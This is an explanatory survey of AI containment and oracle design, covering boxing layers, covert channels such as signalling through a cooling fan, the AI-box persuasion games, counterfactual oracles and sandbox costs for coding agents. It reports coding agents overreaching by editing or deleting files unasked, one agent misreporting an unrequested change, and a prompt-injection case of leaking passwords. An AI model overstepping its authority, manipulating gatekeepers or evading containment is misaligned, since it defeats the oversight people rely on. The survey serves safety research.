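# Keeping predictive and advisory AI systems from acting beyond their role

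## What it means for an AI system only to predict or advise

Many AI systems only give answers, and a person decides what to do with them. For example, a forecasting model gives the chance of rain, and a chatbot explains a clause in a contract. Other systems act themselves by editing files, sending emails or running programs. The difference matters for safety because a system that only answers seems much easier to control than one that acts. This difference can disappear without anyone deciding that it should, and researchers have proposed a range of designs to preserve it.

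Suppose a programmer asks an AI system why a program is slow. The system may explain that the program reads the same file from disk ten thousand times when once would do. It may propose a few lines of code that keep the file in memory, which the programmer can paste in or ignore. Both of these responses leave the program unchanged. But the system may also open the source code, rewrite the function and save the result, which changes the program even though the programmer only asked why it was slow.

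An oracle is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a forum for writing about AI safety, traces the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Given code that reads the same file repeatedly, an oracle might explain the repeated reads or write out a fix as text. A predictor outputs probabilities or forecasts, and its designers do not intend it to choose outcomes. Given the same code, it might assign an 85% probability that keeping the file in memory would halve the running time. An advisory system recommends or explains while a person decides and acts. People use oracles and predictors in this way, so "advisory" describes how a system is used more than how it works. Researchers disagree about whether systems introduced as advisers stay advisers. An agent pursues a task by taking actions itself, usually through software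 tools. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands in a software project.

An older taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, summarised on LessWrong, draws a finer distinction between a question-answerer and an "advisor", a system that answers some version of "what ought we to do?" The question of why a program is slow has a right answer, but whether to fix it by keeping a file in memory depends on what memory costs and how much anyone minds the wait. A system that recommends a fix therefore needs some understanding of what its user values. The taxonomy also treats building an advisor as at least as hard as building an AI that fully shares human values. That seems much too strong for advice about a slow program, but it is less obviously wrong for advice about economic policy.

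Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that advisory systems are attractive because a person stands between each answer and its effects. If a system wrongly explains why a program is slow, the programmer loses only ten minutes, because they can check the explanation, disbelieve it or do nothing. Even so, Armstrong and his colleagues concluded only that oracles, AI systems that just answer questions, are probably safer than AI systems free to act. Their caution is warranted, because the person can prevent only the effects that depend on their judgement, and that judgement can be wrong.

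### Three routes from answering to acting

A system may have a channel that nobody meant to give it. For example, an oracle might run on a company server and save its answers to a folder where an old maintenance program executes any script it finds. An answer containing a script could then change the server before anyone reads it. The safeguard against this is containment, or boxing, which places physical and software limits on every channel by which a system can affect the outside world. Containment is separate from the oracle's role, since a question-answering system can run without it and a game-playing agent can be tightly contained. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in another online reference work on AI safety, notes that writers often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the study of oracles and of boxing as one subject.

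An AI's answers have to leave the box for the system to be useful. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the point that even if the boxing is perfect, the AI can still affect the world through its answers. Readers act on what they read, and often this is innocent. If a predictor forecasts that one module will produce most of next month's bug reports, testers will look hardest at that module and find the most bugs there. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a forecast that a stock will rise, which prompts investors to bid up the price. Both are self-fulfilling predictions, which become true, or truer, because people read them and react.

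The problem is worse if the system is rewarded for influencing what it predicts, which depends on how its developers train it. A reward is a score that the training process gives to an output, and training shifts the system towards outputs that score higher. An episode is the stretch of activity that counts towards the system's rewards. If developers reward the bug predictor for accuracy, and testers read its forecasts, the highest-scoring forecast may be the one that most reliably makes itself come true, rather than the one that would have been right had nobody seen it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a predictor that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, while one that accounts for that influence may have an incentive to use it.

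The length of the episode also matters. An oracle rewarded only for its next answer gains nothing by using that answer to influence later ones. If the reward covers many questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, a series of individually safe answers may be dangerous together. Safeguards for this route therefore target both the system's incentives and its answers. Developers can reward a system only when nobody reads its output, restrict it to a short list of answers judged safe, or keep the consequences of its predictions out of its training signal.

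A system may also have legitimate access to tools that it was not asked to use. A language model produces text, and it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "replace line 40 of this file with the following". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; other software carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation. A permission is a rule in that software that determines whether a request goes through at once, after someone approves it, or never. So a coding agent that rewrites the slow function without being asked has not bypassed its permissions, because the software accepted its request.

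Lim and Neo (2026) tested almost exactly this example in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut them partway through, and had a second AI model continue in the programmer's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions, such as "why is this slow?" They then recorded whether the coding agents did anything beyond reading, and some did. One agent was asked how feasible a change was, made the change, and replied that it was "fully feasible" and already implemented.

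For this route, the safeguards sit between the request and its effect. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks a system can reach. A gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect. Each stops only the actions someone has set it to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model checks actions, and this mode has been the default on several subscription plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the check as targeting actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An unrequested edit to a slow function is none of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the checking model is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not a directive.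 In that design, however, edits inside the project folder skip the check because the user can review them afterwards in the project's version history.

Each safeguard blocks only some of the ways a system can have effects beyond its role. A sealed machine with one text channel can still output a forecast that moves a market, and a predictor with flawless incentives can still run on a server with a badly placed folder. A control on file edits does not stop a programmer from acting on a misleading explanation.

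### Agency as a matter of degree

Agency in these systems is better treated as a matter of degree than as the yes-or-no property that the word "agent" suggests. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, an organisation designing a predictor without goals of its own, describe agency as resting on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier and longer case for the same design, uses the same three pillars.

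A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Giving an editing tool to the oracle that explained the slow program would make it more agentic without changing the model itself. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has none if its training rewards only honest probabilities, but acquires a little if its developers give one category double weight. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and to reason with it.

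Removing a system's affordances may leave its goals in place and only prevent it from pursuing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such a system to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent and yet has "zero affordances". But many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and some spell out messages by blinking, which lets them act through anyone who reads the messages. An oracle can likewise act through its users, so it would have no affordances only if nobody consulted it. The paper grants that even an AI confined to a sandboxed computer keeps some affordances because it interacts with its operators. Limiting affordances also protects people only while the limits last, since any goals the system has will still be there if its network access is restored.

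Removing a system's goal-directedness, rather than its affordances, leaves it with no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction, however vast they are. But someone can put a goal back from outside. For example, a user could ask a pure predictor what a skilled programmer would do next to speed up a program, have a simple script carry out the answer, feed the result back in, and ask again. After twenty rounds the program is different, although the model only made predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this loop as a way a user could turn the system it proposes into an agent, intentionally or not. Language models need even less outside help to pursue a goal. They learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so a prompt that sets up a goal tends to produce text that pursues it.

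Limiting a system's intelligence makes it narrow, like one that can only drive a car. A narrow system still acts and has goals, but it may lack the range of abilities needed to escape control. Limiting intelligence would make an adviser less useful than limiting any other pillar would, because people consult advisers for their knowledge.

The 2025 work argues that eliminating any one pillar of agency would be enough to mitigate most risks of losing control. It still restricts two, affordances and goal-directedness, on the ground that agency comes in degrees and safety needs redundancy. Restricting both seems right, since in practice each is only partly removed.

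An older objection to the whole scheme comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in an essay summarised by LessWrong that goals cannot be separated from intelligence. He reasoned that wrong beliefs far outnumber correct ones, so a system must select to arrive at the correct ones. This selection is optimisation towards a goal, which the system could advance by, for instance, seizing more computers to think with. Fornasiere and colleagues would answer that fitting observations involves no preference about how the world turns out. The dispute depends on whether a process that selects for accurate beliefs also comes to select actions that would make those beliefs more accurate. That depends on details of training, which the general argument does not address.

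### Overreach and other failures

When a coding agent is asked a question about a function and rewrites it, the edit could have several quite different causes. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the example of the slow program can illustrate all four.

Overreach is an action beyond what the user authorised, taken while trying to help. Several papers call it overeager behaviour. The agent correctly finds the repeated reads and fixes them, perhaps well, but without the programmer's permission. In a plain error, the programmer did ask for the fix, but the agent changes a settings file that it mistakes for a test copy and that actually runs the live service. In a hijacking, which security researchers call prompt injection, a comment planted in the source code instructs any AI that reads it to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the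 agent complies. An agent with a hidden goal might speed up the program and slip in code that serves that goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this last failure in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. Lim and Neo also distinguish overreach from scheming and sabotage, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition. Let A be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Let W(op) be whatever an operation op changes in the files, running programs or network connections, and S(op) whatever it reads from places marked in advance as sensitive, such as stored keys. In slightly simplified notation, the operation is overeager when

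op ∉ A, and either W(op) ≠ ∅ or S(op) ≠ ∅.

An unauthorised operation counts only if it alters something or looks at something sensitive. Intentions that are never carried out do not count. The main example is a casual request to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of junk, two project documents, and an old backup holding the only copy of a live database's credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's models, deleted all five files, which would still have passed a capability test because the junk was gone.

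The formula doesn't mention motive, so a hijacked or scheming agent would satisfy it too. Qu and colleagues exclude those cases by using only harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. Nearly all the difficulty in applying the formula comes from the word "implicitly". Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server because of "a misinterpreted instruction". Anthropic classifies this as overeagerness, though it could as easily be called a plain error. The label makes no difference for a gate, since blocking the deletion works in either case, but it matters for training, because an agent that mistook the live settings for a test copy needed better information, while the one that rewrote the slow function already understood the program.

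## Confining a system to a single output channel

Programmers were trying to confine software long before anyone thought of confining an AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For instance, a shop might use a rented program to calculate its taxes. The program has to read the shop's accounts, but the shop doesn't want the program's owner to see them. Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

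Lampson listed several ways the program could leak the accounts. It might write them to a file that its owner reads later, or encode a few figures in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program on the same machine could pick up a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

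Lampson's remedy blocks every channel except the result returned to the customer. The confined program keeps no memory between jobs, any untrusted program it calls must run under the same confinement, and the customer decides what goes into the bill. The supervisor, a trusted part of the operating system, enforces these rules and slows the program down where necessary to hide its pattern of work. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a designer could block every known leak and still miss one. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner commented in 1975 that designers could close the other channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones brought a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

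### From private data to intelligent machines

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers considered using a simulated world to create and confine machines more intelligent than people, while humans studied them from outside. The strictest version would let no information out, which Chalmers called "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). People can't learn anything from a machine they can't observe, and once they observe it, what they learn affects what they do.

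*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposes a protocol that keeps any leak of information very small by letting through only the answers to "safe questions", which people could answer for themselves given enough time. For example, scientists might have two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising and take three years each to test. They could ask the AI which to test first. A bad answer would leave them no worse off than an unlucky guess, and a choice between two options can carry little hidden information. A panel of experts reviews each question, and simple programs with no power to release the AI handle all contact with it.

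Few questions fit this description. The scientists would much rather ask how to design a cure, which they can't work out themselves and couldn't learn from a one-word answer. They might also relax the rules a little each time the AI proved useful. Yampolskiy hoped only that the protocol would delay the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper allowed an oracle to output much more, including answers to open-ended questions such as how to design the cure. The main safeguard was therefore the people who read its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, published by the Oxford institute where all three worked, warns that these readers remain vulnerable to traps and manipulation, or may become dependent on the oracle. It still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That claim is too strong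 if people check an oracle's answers less carefully than they would watch a robot.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy give the box a more modest purpose, which is to let developers test a system before they trust it. Like their shorter paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), the guidelines concern artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Testing such a system may itself be dangerous. The box has to protect the monitoring equipment and the test results as well as the outside world, since a system that could alter its own results might persuade its developers to release it. The safeguards are software with more privileges than the AI, tripwires that shut the system down when they detect something abnormal, and a few carefully screened staff.

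How much information the channel carries depends on how much inconvenience the developers will accept. Babcock and colleagues distinguished three levels of containment. Light containment consists of ordinary firewalls and sandboxes, which let researchers work more or less as usual. Medium containment adds measures that cause modest inconvenience, such as live supervision from outside the box. Heavy containment has to hold even against a superintelligence, and under it the AI might answer only a few yes/no questions. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment because anyone who adopted it would fall behind. They agreed with earlier critics that containment "is not a long-term solution" and saw it as a way to test other safety methods, a much easier aim to defend than holding a superintelligence indefinitely.

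AI companies now use the word "containment" more broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in its assessment of Anthropic, describes containment measures as largely information security, which controls who has access to a model. For the risk of losing control of an AI that acts, the measures also include containing the model itself. Much of what is called containment therefore protects the model from people.

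### The layers of a box

When a laboratory confines an oracle, an AI system that answers questions, the hardware layer should prevent the oracle from tampering with the computer it runs on or signalling through it. An air gap, which physically disconnects the machine from outside networks, does only part of this. Babcock and colleagues point out that a disconnected system could still interfere with its monitors or leave changes in the hardware that outlast the test. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

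The laboratory could also run the oracle in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, to isolate it from the real one. But every major virtual machine and sandbox that Babcock and colleagues looked at had critical flaws within the previous two years. They recommend stacking several different kinds of barrier, so that a single bug doesn't open all of them. Graphics processors, on which most large models run, are a particular problem because their control software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

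Restricting the network stops a system from copying itself elsewhere or acting on other computers. A large model still needs a network, because it runs on many machines that have to exchange data. Babcock and colleagues suggest connecting those machines to each other but not to the internet, and running a trusted program on each to enforce the restriction. A looser option is an allow-list of the outside addresses a system may contact. This is far more convenient, but the laboratory then depends on the security of every site on the list.

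The output channel should carry answers to the people who asked and nothing to anyone else. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and n such answers can distinguish 2ⁿ messages, so thirty can pick out one message from about a billion. A paragraph about a slow program carries far more, and its choice of words could hide a message for another reader. The laboratory can shorten the answers, add random noise to disrupt hidden messages, or limit who sees them. All these measures make the oracle less useful.

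Resetting a system between questions stops it from learning about its operators or pursuing a plan over many answers. Lampson had required confined programs to be memoryless, and the philosopher Toby Ord later proposed an oracle that can only answer yes or no and that its operators reset after each answer. But a reset doesn't erase people's notes, so a later question can reveal an earlier answer to the system. For example, a programmer might write, "you told me to keep the file in memory, so what next?" *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, a book chapter on Ord's proposal, considers whether a hostile oracle could work around the resets. It concludes that this may be possible in principle but remains unclear in practice, partly because the oracle would have to conceal that its answers were dishonest.

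The human gatekeeper's role is to catch whatever the other layers miss and to refuse requests for more access. But a gatekeeper who can open the box could also let the system out. Babcock and colleagues think it helps that few people are involved, because a laboratory can screen and train them, though those same people would face any attempt at manipulation. Untrained staff nearby might also do something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a cable. Alarms may need care too, since a detailed report of an attempted escape could carry a message from the system to its reader. Staff may also switch off a tripwire that keeps giving false alarms.

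### Yudkowsky's AI-box games

In a series of games that began in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether a human gatekeeper could be persuaded to release a confined AI. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could win by refusing to let it out. The two talked by text for at least two hours. By his own account, Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of the five games, including the first two. The players agreed to keep their conversations secret.

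Five games is a very small sample, and the transcripts are not available to read. The gatekeepers were volunteers already interested in the subject, and they may have been unusually willing to follow an argument to its conclusion. They also knew that no real AI would escape, so they had little to lose by giving in. On the other hand, a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. Babcock and colleagues class the games and a later replication as informal studies, and note that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or studied how people might open a box by accident.

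The games show that some people who meant to refuse ended up agreeing. Even without knowing how often this happens, a laboratory can guard against it by giving no single person the power to release the system.

### Why no perfect harm-checker can exist

A laboratory might replace the gatekeeper with a program that inspects an AI and decides whether it is safe to run. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such program can be perfect. Their argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve it. If one existed, someone could write a program that used the method to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

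Suppose that a perfect harm-checker does exist, and call it Harm(R, D). For any program R and input D, it always finishes, and it returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. Now take any program T with an input I, where nobody knows whether T will finish. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people.

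T runs in isolation, so it harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T finishes. It follows that

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with the harm-checker could therefore find out whether T halts by using it to check HaltHarm, without running either program. That would solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing showed is impossible, so the perfect harm-checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case.

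The proof rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. A laboratory could use one that sometimes rejected safe programs, as long as it never accepted a harmful one. Such a checker might reject any program that contains HarmHumans(), so it would reject HaltHarm whatever T was. That would be a mistake when T runs forever, because the harmful step never happens, but the laboratory would lose only a program that would never have finished. The contradiction disappears because no one can infer from a rejection whether T halts. A checker that rejected everything would also be safe, so the value of a cautious checker depends on how many useful programs it could accept.

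A laboratory could also accept only restricted programs. For example, an oracle that does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, and stops after at most a thousand words, will always halt. *On Controllability of AI* notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling, and that approximate checkers could have a very small error rate, though never zero. But they argue that restrictions can't help with superintelligence, because it would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input to solve problems like epidemics.

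That doesn't follow, because although a general language can express programs that nobody can check, nobody has to run those programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. No general method can identify busy beavers, and when the paper came out nobody had settled the case of programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled it with a computer-checked proof, confirming a candidate that two researchers had found in 1989. People can therefore solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, although even for programs this small the proof came 35 years after the candidate.

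The theorem also has little bearing on boxes in the ordinary sense. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, which requires a prediction about each program. An air gap isolates every program, so it requires no prediction. The proof even depends on isolation, since it assumes that T can't harm anyone while cut off from the world.

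### What confinement costs in use

The best evidence on the drawbacks of restrictions comes from coding agents, although they are confined much more loosely than anything Yampolskiy had in mind. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve coding agents the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out by typing commands. Each agent tried every task three times in each of three environments.

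In the open environment, the agents had full administrator privileges, unrestricted network access and a file system they could write to. In the non-root environment, they ran as ordinary users, with the network and files still open. The strictest environment, which drew on security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limited privileges further, restricted the network to an allow-list of 205 domains and made files read-only outside a small workspace. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered them only when an action failed.

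All twelve agents did worse in the strictest environment, with success rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Some of the decline was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something the rules prohibited, such as installing a program in a protected folder.

| Outcome (% of attempts) | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
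| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

About three quarters of the fall in success came when the agents lost administrator powers. Adding the network limits, read-only files and tighter privileges lowered success by less than two more points. That is a fairly small loss for a much smaller reach, but the agents' average cost per task across all 89 tasks also rose, by 16% for the least affected agent and 167% for the most affected.

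Davidovich and colleagues had complete records of blocked actions for 2,051 of the attempts in the strictest environment. In 675 of these, about a third, the agent was blocked at least once. Network blocks were the most common, and an agent that met one went on to meet 10.5 on average. The agents rarely gave up. In the 200 attempts the researchers read, from two of the tasks, nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code. These workarounds stayed within the rules, but the same persistence would be worrying in a system whose confinement had a flaw.

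The experiment measured the downsides of the restrictions but didn't test whether they would hold against an agent trying to escape. There is little comparative evidence on that. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Rashidi also confirmed four publicly disclosed security flaws, since patched, in coding agents or the software they run on. Two were in Claude Code, and another let a program escape its container, a common kind of sandbox, and reach the host machine's files.

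By the standards of Babcock and colleagues, even the strictest of these environments is closer to light containment than to heavy. An oracle with a single text channel couldn't have carried out the tasks, since it could only have told someone which commands to type. That person might well have typed them, and even perfect containment of the oracle wouldn't have prevented that.

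## Removing the incentive to steer the world through answers

Containment can't stop an oracle from influencing its readers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke looked for ways to reward it that would leave it nothing to gain from that influence. They began with the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that gives whatever output brings it the most reward. At least one possible output, which they call e, would eventually lead to the oracle's release. It might be a bribe, a threat, or advice whose side effects end in someone opening the box. Since escape brings the highest reward available, the oracle outputs e whatever the question was.

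Nobody knows whether such an answer exists for any real system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it does because a design that is safe with the most capable oracle should also be safe with weaker ones. One such design switches the oracle off, ending its episode, before anyone reads its answer. This removes its incentive to give e, but also its incentive to give a good answer.

### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

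Developers could instead reward the oracle for being right. A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation, provided the report does not affect the outcome. A common one is the negative squared error,

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²,

where F is the quantity in question and o is the forecast. Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. A forecast of 6 misses by 2 either way and scores −4. A forecast of 8 is either perfect or off by 4, so it scores −8 on average. In general, if the outcome has mean m and variance V (a measure of how widely it spreads), then

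expected score = −(m − o)² − V.

The forecaster can't change V by reporting something different, so it does best by reporting m.

Once people act on the forecast, both m and V depend on o. The forecaster can then raise its score by making the world easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the true probability becomes

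f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all remain correct after readers have reacted to them. Forecasts like these, for which f(p) = p, are called fixed points. Applying the squared-error score to the formula gives these results:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
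| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain. That forecast is slightly wrong, and it makes a run almost certain at a bank for which a forecast of 10% would have been correct. It scores well because an almost certain event is easy to predict.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent this problem with diagrams in which squares are a system's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. When a system learns to label photographs, its answers don't affect the correct labels, so no arrow runs from answer to label. When it forecasts a share price that traders will react to, one arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world, and another runs from there to its reward. If investors trust the system, it could forecast that a company's shares will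 be worthless, frighten them into bankrupting the company, and receive full reward for accuracy. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives a test for such incentives: once the analyst has removed any observations that don't help the system decide, the system can have an incentive to control part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to its reward.

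A path of arrows gives a model an incentive to steer, but a trained model may still not do so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways steering could start. A model might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition between models or companies might favour those whose forecasts come true. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly when its forecasts begin to affect outcomes. Or developers might replace gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, with one that rewards influence. These are arguments about what could happen, and they apply most to systems that can model their own readers.

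### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle produces its answer o, a random process hides it with some small probability ε, say one in a hundred. They call this hiding an erasure event, E. If E happens, no person ever sees o. An automated system stores the answer until the true value of F is known, then gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o). If E doesn't happen, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

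Let I_E equal 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the oracle's expected reward is

𝔼(R) = ε · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E).

The factor ε is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on which one is best. In the cases that remain, nobody reads o, so o can't influence F. The proviso in the definition of a proper scoring rule therefore holds, and the best answer is

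o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The escape answer e has lost its appeal. It can work only on a reader, and by the time a reader sees it the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero.

Everitt and colleagues draw this design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which they don't. The answer still affects the first copy, but only the second affects the reward. The oracle therefore influences the actual world but has no incentive to steer it in any particular direction.

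Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the effect with invented companies. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the undisturbed profit would have been 6, the counterfactual oracle answers 6. Investors and customers react, and the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast that came exactly true would have to satisfy

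o = 4.2 + 0.6o,

which gives o = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the world where people read it would announce 10.5 and be perfectly right, having raised the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle is wrong by 1.8.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 such companies, whose undisturbed profits ran from 25 down to 0. It received feedback only after erasures. As erasures accumulated, the error on answers that nobody read fell to zero. The error on published answers did not, because the network was forecasting what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts. With perfect training and each company coming up equally often, the formula implies a mean squared error of about 19 on published answers, or a typical miss of more than 4. The experiment confirms the algebra in a very simple case, but it doesn't test whether a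 capable system would manipulate anyone, since this network had no means of planning to.

The need to grade answers automatically rules out many questions. The grading system must be able to measure F, and someone has to make sure that F has a value to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. The oracle's reward for a question about the climate in 2100 would be delayed by decades, and "How should we design a cure?" has no number to check.

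Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from answers that nobody gets to use. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 5,000 graded answers takes half a million questions. A higher erasure probability ε would speed up learning but waste more answers. The grader must also resist tampering. An answer that exploited a bug in the grading software could earn a high reward, and nobody would read it, because only erased answers are graded.

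People must also accept going without an answer when one is erased. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer becomes a forecast for a world in which they read the second one's answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post announcing the work, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that n erasures in a row have probability εⁿ, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. Users who had seen that many erasures would probably be frustrated and behave strangely, and the oracle would be forecasting a world affected by that behavior. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again, although rarer erasures mean slower learning.

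Another commenter asked why anyone should assume that the oracle cares only about the current episode. Without that assumption, it could answer e every time and wait for someone to read it. Armstrong replied that developers choose the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time. That determines what the oracle is rewarded for, but a trained system may not pursue exactly that reward, and the mathematics assumes that it does.

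Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids wasting answers by moving the erasures into the oracle's planning. The oracle learns a model of the real world, in which people read its answers, but it chooses each answer using an altered copy of that model in which people always see a blank screen. Real users never lose an answer, but if they never see a blank screen, the oracle has no direct evidence of how they would respond to one. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable for questions about next week's weather but doubtful for questions about a crisis that everyone is watching.

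A forecast for a world without forecasts can also mislead the people who read it. Suppose a counterfactual oracle predicts a large wave of infections, the government closes schools, and the wave never arrives. Holtman considers such self-defeating forecasts desirable when people ask about risks, because they want a warning they can prove wrong. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle is describing the wrong world, since anyone who asks a question knows they will read the answer. The objection is strongest when the forecast itself changes what happens, as when a founder asks whether her startup will succeed and her investors will also see the answer. Readers could correct for this if they knew how others would react, as anyone who knew the company formula could turn 6 into 7.8, but nobody knows the formula in real markets.

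### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. This low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list L of answers judged safe. The escape answer e may still exist, but it isn't on the list. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. No one has a good way to make that estimate, so it is probably the weakest part of the design.

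The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people have read its answer. If L is a list of shares and the question is which will do best next week, the reward might be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of shares and r(o) is the final rank of the one the oracle named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

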